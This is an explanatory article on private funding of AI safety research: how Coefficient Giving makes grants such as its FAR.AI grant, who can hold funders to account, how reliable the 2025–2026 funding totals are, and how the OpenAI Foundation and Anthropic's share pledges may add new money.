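# Philanthropic funding of AI safety and the accountability of its funders

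## What is AI safety philanthropy, and to whom could it answer?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving, without expectation of profit, that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harms range from deliberate misuse to catastrophic accidents, and the money pays for research, policy work and training people. A funder supplies the money or decides where it goes. A grantmaker's job is to find, assess and recommend grants, and a grantee receives them. By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide published by 80,000 Hours, reports that Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025. 80,000 Hours got this unpublished figure directly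 from Coefficient, which is also its main funder.

### One grant, from donor to research group

In September 2025 Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, recommended a grant of $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. The money was for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team, according to the copy of the grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*.

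The word "recommended" is literal, because the staff who investigate grants work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC, that generally does not pay grants itself. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual route. An investigator picks out a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes up the idea for senior colleagues. If they like it, an investigation follows, typically lasting one to three months (four to six for complex and multi-year grants) and taking around 20 hours of the grantee's time. Leadership then approves or declines, often within two weeks. An approved recommendation goes to a body that can pay, such as the couple's own Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs legal checks and makes the formal decision.

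The paying body formally decides, but over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approved have gone on to receive money, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request. So Coefficient's staff and leadership almost certainly chose FAR.AI. The donors may still have a say, since staff may know what they will accept. Tuna chairs the LLC's board and Moskovitz sits on it, which gives the couple two of the four seats listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Forbes India reports that Tuna does not usually talk to grantees but has a weekly walking meeting with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. The couple's control is easier to see over whole areas of work than over single grants. 80,000 Hours notes that Good Ventures has in the past stopped funding some of the sub-causes that Coefficient's staff worked on.

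*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026) sets out FAR.AI's plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support at least 20 fellows annually, start a team on technical governance (for example, ways to verify what AI developers claim about safety), and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. FAR.AI thanked five principal supporters and presented the mix of funders as a source of independence. But Coefficient's September grant alone equals about 96% of $30 million. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, and the total is somewhat over $30 million, but one funder still appears to have provided most of the money.

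After making a grant, Coefficient by default asks for no formal written report, though the law sometimes requires it or its partners to collect one. The investigator checks in, often every six months, and a grantee that wants a renewal goes through a new investigation that looks more closely at its work so far. Renewal is when a group in FAR.AI's position has to account for its work to someone who can refuse it further funding.

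FAR.AI also makes grants, using a separate $12 million from Coefficient to support academics and independent researchers, including a group at ETH Zurich that studies how AI systems with superhuman abilities fail. FAR.AI's *Programs* explains that the organization considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. Researchers without a nominator currently have no way to apply. Several intermediaries separate the researchers who receive grants from the couple whose fortune pays for them.

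### The vehicles

Funders call this last arrangement regranting, which means giving money to someone who then chooses the final recipients. The other common vehicles differ in who holds the money and who may direct it.

A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, is a charity under US law that is usually funded by one person, family or company and must follow special rules on spending and disclosure. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction; Stanford PACS's *The Philanthropy Toolkit* calls it, in effect, a philanthropic investment account. Most of the couple's giving passes through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds.

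A philanthropic LLC is a limited liability company that a donor uses for giving, with few of a foundation's duties to disclose or pay out. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Reimagined Philanthropy* (2024) counts it among the newer forms. (Coefficient Giving LLC shares the legal form, but its main business is to employ the people who give advice.)

A pooled fund combines money from several donors under one set of decision-makers. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five supporters, is an example. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set it up in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum says it has over $10 million. Another pooled fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, made small grants from 2017 and closed in 2026. Its parent organisation replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund that has a full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes this as a bet that a lot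 of philanthropic money is about to arrive.

### From a $10 million gift to a field

Before 2015, there was little AI safety work to fund, and few people funded it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, spoke in 2011 with the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's major donors. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists these conversations. They did not lead to a grant programme at the time.

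This changed in January 2015, when Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer organisation, after its conference in Puerto Rico. Most of the money was to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised. FLI invited proposals for a first $6 million. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and a panel chose 37 projects.

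Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures. Its staff read the applications with the help of Dario Amodei, an outside adviser who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that there were more good proposals than money to fund them, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Part of the difficulty was that Musk's terms required FLI to pay out $2 million a year for three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if any project was shorter. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes all this with unusual frankness. It lists friendships between staff and applicants, and includes a complaint that FLI's summary had led Open Philanthropy to expect more very strong proposals than it found.

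The next year Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called this a larger bet than the organisation was placing on any other area that year, though not necessarily in money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell, and Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Estimates of AI safety giving, for both early and later years, depend heavily on what is counted. For example, 80,000 Hours puts the 2017 total from all donors at around $9 million, which cannot include the whole OpenAI grant.

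Funding for policy work grew more slowly. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 with at least some governance purpose, 17 of them from 2020. Several went to think tanks in Washington. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University received a grant in 2019, and six years later it was among the five supporters that FAR.AI thanked. Funding for training grew too, and Open Philanthropy eventually ran a standing programme for what it called capacity-building, which was open to organisations and individuals, including those with part-time projects. The 2015 competition had mostly paid small teams to do research. The 2025 grant to FAR.AI covered research, governance and training at a single organisation, and was more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy had contributed to the whole competition.

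### What accountability would mean here

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test, whereas in everyday use the word can mean almost any sort of good conduct. Under this definition, an actor must explain its conduct to a specific forum, meaning a person or body entitled to hear the explanation. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may then face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not be imposed by the forum itself.

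Publication alone does not meet this test, because it does not oblige anyone to answer a reader's questions. The public entry for the FAR.AI grant provides transparency, but it contributes to accountability only if someone can use it to question Coefficient and ensure that the answer has consequences.

This definition is difficult to apply to private donors because Bovens was writing about European bodies that exercise public authority, and private donors exercise none. The argument for demanding an account from them anyway is that a funder of this size influences who studies a danger to everyone and which policy ideas governments hear, while the people exposed to the danger had no part in choosing the funder. The argument against is that giving is voluntary. A billionaire who spent the same sum on yachts would owe nobody a justification, and a donor who had to satisfy a wide public in 2015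 might well have avoided a subject that few people then took seriously. The two sides disagree about whether influence over a shared risk creates a duty to account for the money, even though it belongs to the donor.

Whatever one thinks is owed, it is possible to ask who could in fact call a funder to account.

Donors can hold a funder to account when it is a grantmaking organisation that spends their money. They can ask it anything and can stop funding it. The relationship between Coefficient and Good Ventures passes every part of Bovens's test, but no one has similar power over the donors themselves.

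Grantees and applicants see a funder's conduct most closely, and they have the most to lose by complaining. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to believe praise that may be due to one's position of power. Applicants to the 2015 competition were a partial exception. They told Open Philanthropy about unclear rules and downward pressure on budgets, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly for those reasons. Dropping out has some consequence for the funder, but it is a much more realistic option for a professor with other sources of money than for a small nonprofit that depends on one funder.

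Peers (other funders and researchers in the field) have the knowledge to judge a grant. They can criticise it in public or decline to share the cost of the next one. But many of them rely on the same few donors as the work they would be judging, which limits their independence.

Regulators and courts can compel funders to answer and can punish them, but they examine whether a gift was lawful and charitable, and a foolish research grant can easily be both.

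That leaves the public, which bears the risk but has no established procedure for asking about it. Journalists can do some of the asking, but only about what has already become known. Bovens counts a journalist as a possible forum, and bad press can hurt an organisation that wants to attract other donors, as Coefficient now does.

### Why the usual signals are weak

An explanation is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is true. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen as saying that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Of these, causality is the hardest to establish for AI safety grants.

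Most organisations get some correction from outside. A company with a bad product loses customers, and a government with a bad policy may lose an election. The users of AI safety research rarely pay for it, so a research group can keep its income for years as long as it satisfies one funder. A funder spending an existing fortune doesn't need to satisfy any outside source of money.

Other charities lack customers too, but some can count results. In global health, Coefficient often estimates the years of healthy life that a grant will save, and the head of the Malaria Consortium, a large grantee, told Forbes India that the amount of data Coefficient asked for was "huge". 80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers in AI safety rely mostly on heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants. They can't easily judge grants by outcomes. If the goal is to prevent a catastrophe,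 a decade without one could mean that the grants worked, that they made no difference, or that the danger was small all along. A catastrophe would not prove the grants useless either, since they might have made it less likely.

A grant can also do harm. Open Philanthropy's governance post uses the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal, such as tighter regulation in the US and Europe, would make things better or worse. Its example is a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If there is instead a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 100 units, the expected benefit falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. An outsider who saw only that the grant had reached its immediate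 goal could not tell which case was true.

Delay also makes grants hard to evaluate. Open Philanthropy wrote of the 2015 grants that "we do not expect to be able to say with confidence" how far the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits lay in the long-term growth of the field. It planned to track publications and conference talks instead. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the 2015 grant competition, later defended growth of the field as a yardstick in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He conceded that growth might not be the right strategy but said that it at least gave funders something to measure. The trouble with this measure is that funding produces growth almost automatically, because paying for more researchers increases their number.

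Only some of FAR.AI's targets can be checked against records. Anyone with access to its staff list and calendar could confirm within the three years of the grant whether it had met its targets of 30 researchers, 20 fellows a year and a third workshop. By 2028 it also aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" and for influence on the safety standards that leading AI companies adopt. Somebody will have to judge whether a result was a breakthrough and whether a company would have adopted a standard without FAR.AI's influence.

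## How much money is there, and how far can the totals be trusted?

Several large funders publish no annual total for AI safety. The most detailed recent source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people post projects for donors to fund, and it is itself a small funder listed in the bulletin's table. The 1 November 2026 edition lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information.

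| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder, financed mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn | A staff member's post about planned giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
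| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | A ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m | A plan in a job advert of August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process financed by Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant process modelled on SFF's | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
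| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | about $0 | $11m | Grants up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Programme of a Berlin foundation | no figure | about $10m | €50m over three to seven years |
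| Manifund | Open funding platform | $6m | $8m | Grants up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2m | $4m | The LTFF's remaining money |
| **Sum** | | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient's $409 million is 72% of the 2025 total. Longview Philanthropy is next with 11%, and no other funder reaches 7%. Small donors contribute very little. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund open to anyone. They gave an average of about $690, and their combined donations were about 0.25% of the year's total. Longview is now closing the fund.

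The 2026 column is mostly a forecast, unlike the 2025 column, which mostly records past funding. Of the seven largest entries for 2026, only SFF's is based on a published list of grants. The 2025 column is also incomplete. It has no figure for Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which Manifund discusses separately, although the institute's eight grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, more than Manifund itself moved that year.

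### Four totals for one funder

Most of the uncertainty about 2025 concerns Coefficient, because a 10% error in its figure would be more than everything Macroscopic gave. There are at least four figures in circulation for Coefficient's AI safety giving that year.

The lowest total is $324.3 million, the amount Coefficient Giving's public grants database shows for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the year's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. 80,000 Hours gives an unpublished figure of over $400 million. Manifund reaches $409.3 million by adding $85 million from a second fund, the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, to the database figure.

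The $351 million is larger than the total for Coefficient's whole AI fund. One would expect it to be smaller, because Coefficient's description of the figure does not mention the AI policy work it also funds. Part of the reason may be how Coefficient categorizes its grants. Open Philanthropy's June 2025 grants list put $1,647,005 for the London Initiative for Safe AI and $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a count of only the AI category would have missed both.

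Manifund deals with this by counting the second fund in full. That probably overstates the total a little, since Coefficient's capacity-building work also supports events on catastrophic risks other than AI and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. But Manifund cannot count grants that never appeared in the database, so its $409 million total contains errors in both directions. Its rough agreement with the 80,000 Hours figure is reassuring.

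Coefficient is the dominant funder whichever figure is used for its giving. The other funders in the table gave about $157 million in 2025. Coefficient's share of the total is 67% using the $324.3 million figure, 69% using $351 million, and 72% using $409 million.

Some much larger published figures cover giving to all causes, not just AI safety. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and more than $4 billion since they began, with the largest share going to global health. Coefficient's $1 billion total is particularly easy to mistake for AI safety spending, because it expects to commit about that much to AI safety alone in 2026.

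### Gaps in the grants database

The database is much less reliable for 2026. Manifund counts 75 grants in it worth $240.6 million from the AI fund and 13 worth $46.3 million from the GCR fund, or about $287 million for the year so far. But Coefficient reports that it committed $352 million in August alone.

The database is missing three large grants that Coefficient has announced elsewhere. Coefficient gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). Redwood Research, a technical lab, will get more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together these grants come to over $240 million, about as much as all the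 grants the database lists for the AI fund in 2026.

Delay is the most likely explanation. Coefficient keeps publishing back-dated grants for months, and it also seems to re-date or reclassify some grants. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, so figures quoted from the database need an access date. Delay explains Resolution less well, because Coefficient announced it in July and still had not listed it at the start of November.

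These gaps are visible only because Coefficient wrote about the grants publicly. Grants that it neither listed nor announced would not show up this way, and Manifund does not know how much money such grants total.

Adding up news reports doesn't always give a reliable total. Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* on 4 September that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant. Days later, Coefficient gave its figure of more than $70 million over two years. The $36 million is about half of that, so it might be one year of the same grant, but it might equally be a separate, earlier grant. Somebody adding up press reports could easily count Redwood at $36 million, $70 million or $106 million.

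EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, has the same problem as Coefficient. Its public database lists 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million, while its payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The database is the more detailed record, but it is missing about 14% of the money.

### Money promised and money paid

Coefficient's annual figures are commitments (money promised or approved) rather than disbursements (money paid out). The difference matters little for one-year grants, but many of the new grants last two or three years.

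Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended $70 million over two years for Redwood and a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Together, the two grants add $138 million to commitments. If Coefficient pays in equal yearly parts, Redwood gets $35 million a year and Epoch about $23 million, so the two groups have around $58 million to spend in the first year and the other $80 million pays for later work.

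Commitments therefore grow faster than research whenever a funder moves to bigger and longer grants. Coefficient has done this, and most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that it has ever made date from 2026. Such grants are useful because an organisation that knows its income for three years can hire people and sign leases, but they make the 2026 total a poor measure of the work that AI safety groups did that year.

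The gap between money announced and money paid out is widest at the OpenAI Foundation. According to Manifund's notes, Inside Philanthropy reported in late September that the foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved grant agreements, whether or not the money has been paid out.

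SFF's total consists of recommended grants, which can still change. On 30 September 2026, SFF announced $64.58 million in recommended grants for its main round. Two weeks later the figure was $63.13 million, after changes that included the public withdrawal of one recommendation.

Investments make the accounts harder still to read. Coefficient and Good Ventures plan to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and, by default, to donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation has described an August 2026 grant under this arrangement as the largest it has ever received from Coefficient. Because the same money finances a technology company and then benefits a malaria charity, it could reasonably appear under either cause, or by accident under both. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, so how it classifies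 them will visibly affect its totals.

### Testing the 2026 sum

How much of the $1.85 billion would survive a sceptical reading?

Coefficient's entry matters most. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. But Coefficient said in a September 2026 post that it was "on track to commit over $1 billion" to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and it gave a separate figure for biosecurity of more than $150 million so far that year. If Manifund's description is right, at least $150 million should be subtracted from the $1 billion to exclude biosecurity. Coefficient's post is the more direct source, though, and on its wording no subtraction is needed.

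The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is less certain because it is Manifund's extrapolation. It is based on the grants of more than $130 million that the foundation was finalising in June for what it calls AI resilience, with more to come. By 1 November the foundation had published no list of those grants. It also counts cybersecurity, defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people as resilience, so some of the money may go to work that other funders in the table would not call AI safety. Counting only the $130 million lowers the sum by $120 million.

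For AISTOF, Manifund's own grants database, Trace, has $25 million in 2026, not $40 million, and most of that is a lump estimate too.

The double counting that can be traced is small. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes grants with what it receives, so at worst all $11 million in BlueDot's row is also in Coefficient's. The LTFF is passing on roughly $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons. AISTOF gave $2.8 million through Manifund by the start of November. These three overlaps total less than $17 million, under 1% of the sum. A larger overlap is possible if Coefficient's total includes the $29 million that Moskovitz is giving through SFF, or if donors whom Longview advises also give through another fund in the table.

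Making all of these deductions except the last two leaves about $1.55 billion, which is still more than two and a half times the 2025 sum.

Longview's $200 million is harder to test. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put the figure at $350 million by doubling the $177 million increase in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 ($89 million) and June ($266 million). But large gifts don't arrive evenly through the year, and the November edition went back to Longview's own target of $200 million, even though Longview had taken down the page that stated it. This change of method alone lowered the annual total by $150 million, more than Macroscopic and Lightcone Commons together expect to give.

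### Growth since 2017

Estimates for earlier years are rougher. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, by Stephen McAleese, collects several. The $9 million figure for 2017 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism community spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million.

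These figures are not enough to establish a trend. The 2019 figure covers only one community and comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it shares any gaps the database had then. Ord's range is so wide that spending could have risen or fallen a lot between 2019 and 2020. The figures do support the looser claim that the whole field cost at most tens of millions of dollars a year around 2020. Several individual grants are now each larger than that.

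Coefficient's own series is better evidence of the recent rise than the bulletin, because one organisation reports all three years for the same kinds of work. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, roughly a sixfold increase in two years. The 2026 figure is a projection from September, and all three figures are commitments, so spending by grantees has almost certainly grown more slowly.

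### A critic's tally

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who is critical of the field, maps the groups that campaign on AI risk and traces their funding. According to Fortune (2025), she has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI, and has traced much of their money to a small circle of donors in the effective altruism movement. Fortune names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. By her count in 2025, these donors had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The total on her October 2026 map is $2.88 billion.

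The 2025 tally differs from the bulletin's sums in at least two ways. It adds up gifts from many years, while the bulletin covers one year at a time. If the $2.88 billion is cumulative too, it is not an estimate of the field's annual spending and cannot be compared with a company's annual budget. The tally also starts from donors, while the bulletin starts from the organisations that hand out the money. The bulletin has no rows for Buterin or Bankman-Fried. It does have rows for the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which Fortune does not name as donors.

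Manifund launched Trace in August 2026, and by November it listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, reached a total of the same order, so the field's supporters have little to dispute about the amount. The two sides disagree about what the money is for. Manifund counts a grant to a university lab that studies how neural networks work as AI safety funding, but it would take some argument to call that grant part of a campaign for regulation. A single total doesn't show that difference, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

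### Companies and governments

The bulletin's table leaves out AI companies' own safety teams and probably most government spending. Reliable totals for either are hard to find. There are only scattered programmes, several of which mix public, corporate and philanthropic money.

The clearest case is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, but nobody has published how much each contributed. Adding the £27 million to the table would count AISTOF's and Schmidt's contributions twice, while leaving it out omits the money from the government and the companies. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability (understanding how AI systems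 work inside) and control (keeping them within limits). Its second cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each.

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The average of $50 million a year would place Nvidia seventh in Manifund's table for 2026, but that figure depends on the price set for the computing time. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has committed $5 million, partly in the time of experts from its own platform. Manifund excludes both commitments from its table.

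These programmes can't substitute for the missing totals because they are only the part of companies' safety spending that outsiders can see. A company's largest contribution to safety may be the salaries and computing time of its own researchers.

### Set against capital spending

Advocates of more funding often compare AI safety philanthropy with what companies spend on building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results, up from $410 billion in 2025. Using the bulletin's totals for AI safety philanthropy, that is about $390 of capital spending for every philanthropic dollar in 2026 and about $720 in 2025.

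The ratio helps show who can outbid whom, because safety researchers need chips and skilled people and compete for both with companies whose budgets set the price. Tuna made a similar point to Forbes India, arguing that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable and creating immense pressure to move fast.

The ratio is a poor measure of safety effort. Capital spending goes largely on long-lasting equipment and data centres, which also serve ordinary cloud customers, search and advertising. It leaves out most of what AI developers pay their researchers. Philanthropy, meanwhile, is only one source of money for safety. The ratio would not change if a company doubled its own safety team, but it would improve if a company postponed a data centre, even though the delay made nothing safer.

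The amount of work a dollar buys also varies, and tripling the money does not triple the work when people are scarce. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to plan for higher salaries so that they can compete for top people. That may well be wise, but it means some of the new money goes to paying each researcher more. Coefficient also reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

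Spending can also be compared with what reducing the risk would be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than the country's annual output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, and the study concludes that annual spending of 5% of GDP could be justified. With US output at roughly $30 trillion, that is about $1.5 trillion a year, or about 800 times the bulletin's sum for 2026.

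This calculation depends on the 1%, which is a judgement about a risk nobody has measured. It also gives the value of removing the risk, but the case for spending depends on how much of the risk each extra dollar would remove. If researchers had no useful way to spend the next billion dollars, giving them the money would not be justified, however valuable it would be to avoid the catastrophe.

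## Where does the money come from, and how secure is it?

Most AI safety philanthropy comes from shares in a few technology companies. Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook (now Meta), and Jaan Tallinn's with Skype. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq, which gave its seven founders and many of its staff the means to donate on the same scale or larger.

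### The older fortunes

Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that the couple moved this stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. If the nonprofit keeps the shares, it would lose as much in a crash as the couple would have.

Tallinn invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round and also holds cryptocurrency. For several years he publicly promised to fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum platform. By his own account, this set a minimum of $23.8 million for 2023, and he funded about $44 million.

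Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the restructured company would exceed $100 billion. The restructuring took effect that October and left the foundation with a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. Fortune (2026) notes that the foundation keeps control through its power to appoint every director, so it could probably sell some shares without giving up control.

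The foundation has promised more than 100 times what it has paid out. At the restructuring it committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health research and AI resilience. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million, equal to about 3% of that commitment, and had paid out only a quarter of the $815 million. The amount approved probably lies between the announced and paid sums, because a grant normally needs approval before payment. Taylor announced the first round of grants, $50 million for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. AI resilience is closer to AI safety, but the foundation had not published its list of grantees in that area as of 1 November.

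### What Anthropic's listing created

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's summary of the final prospectus, values the company at about $1.10 trillion at that price. The more common figure of $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts options and shares promised to staff and others.

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL values the pledged equity at $112 billion at the offer price, so their total equity is worth about $140 billion.

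Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and the company matches them. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

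The newer Anthropic Public Benefit Fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the starting value from which those rises would be measured. UA.News has since reported that it is the offer price, which means the board could first add shares at about $124.50 a share. The first public trade, at $111.50, was already two-thirds of the way from the offer price to that level.

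| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Who picks the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | about 1.35 billion | $112bn | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | nearly 850 million | about $70bn | Anthropic |
| Company match | more than 550 million in reserve | about $46bn | Staff, through the gifts they make |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | about $20bn | Staff |

The share counts for founders and staff are inferred from dollar estimates, and the staff estimate is TechCrunch's, so the bottom row is the least reliable. TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion uses a price of $95 a share and excludes the founders. The four rows total about $248 billion and 16% of the fully diluted shares. Anthropic's own figure of "roughly 20%" dates from October, before the company issued almost 1.3 billion new shares in the listing and a concurrent private sale.

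### Which promises bind

Anthropic's match of its employees' share donations looks like the most secure source of money. UA.News reports that Anthropic told regulators it had reserved 550 million shares to meet its obligations to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. But the company owes a matching share only when an employee gives one, and some employees may not follow through.

The founders' pledge depends on seven people keeping their word. A pledge is enforceable only if the donor has signed an agreement that another party can take to court, and press accounts of the prospectus mention no such agreement. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of peril around AI may spur AI donors to give sooner.

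Sultan and Shah reported that the Public Benefit Fund's 5% stake was subject to stockholder approval when Anthropic announced it. UA.News now describes the fund as holding the shares, but the fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have moved within the company. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that the company had given no timetable for distributing money, no eligibility criteria and no detailed governance rules. Further additions of 2% are entirely at the board's discretion. The only restriction Anthropic has announced is that none of the equity will go to lobbying or political giving.

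The founders have a large say in this fund as well as in their own gifts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders directs a single share with 50.1% of the vote on key corporate matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the fund's shares carry no votes, and that employees hold a special class of votes almost in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who pledge shares therefore gain some influence over the company as well as a match.

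### When the shares can move

Very little of this money can reach a charity in 2026, because Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not freely sell their shares. The founders sold 23.65 million shares, or 1.4% of their holding, in the offering for about $2 billion. Most of the rest stays locked until Anthropic reports its third-quarter 2027 results, or until 18 November 2027 at the latest.

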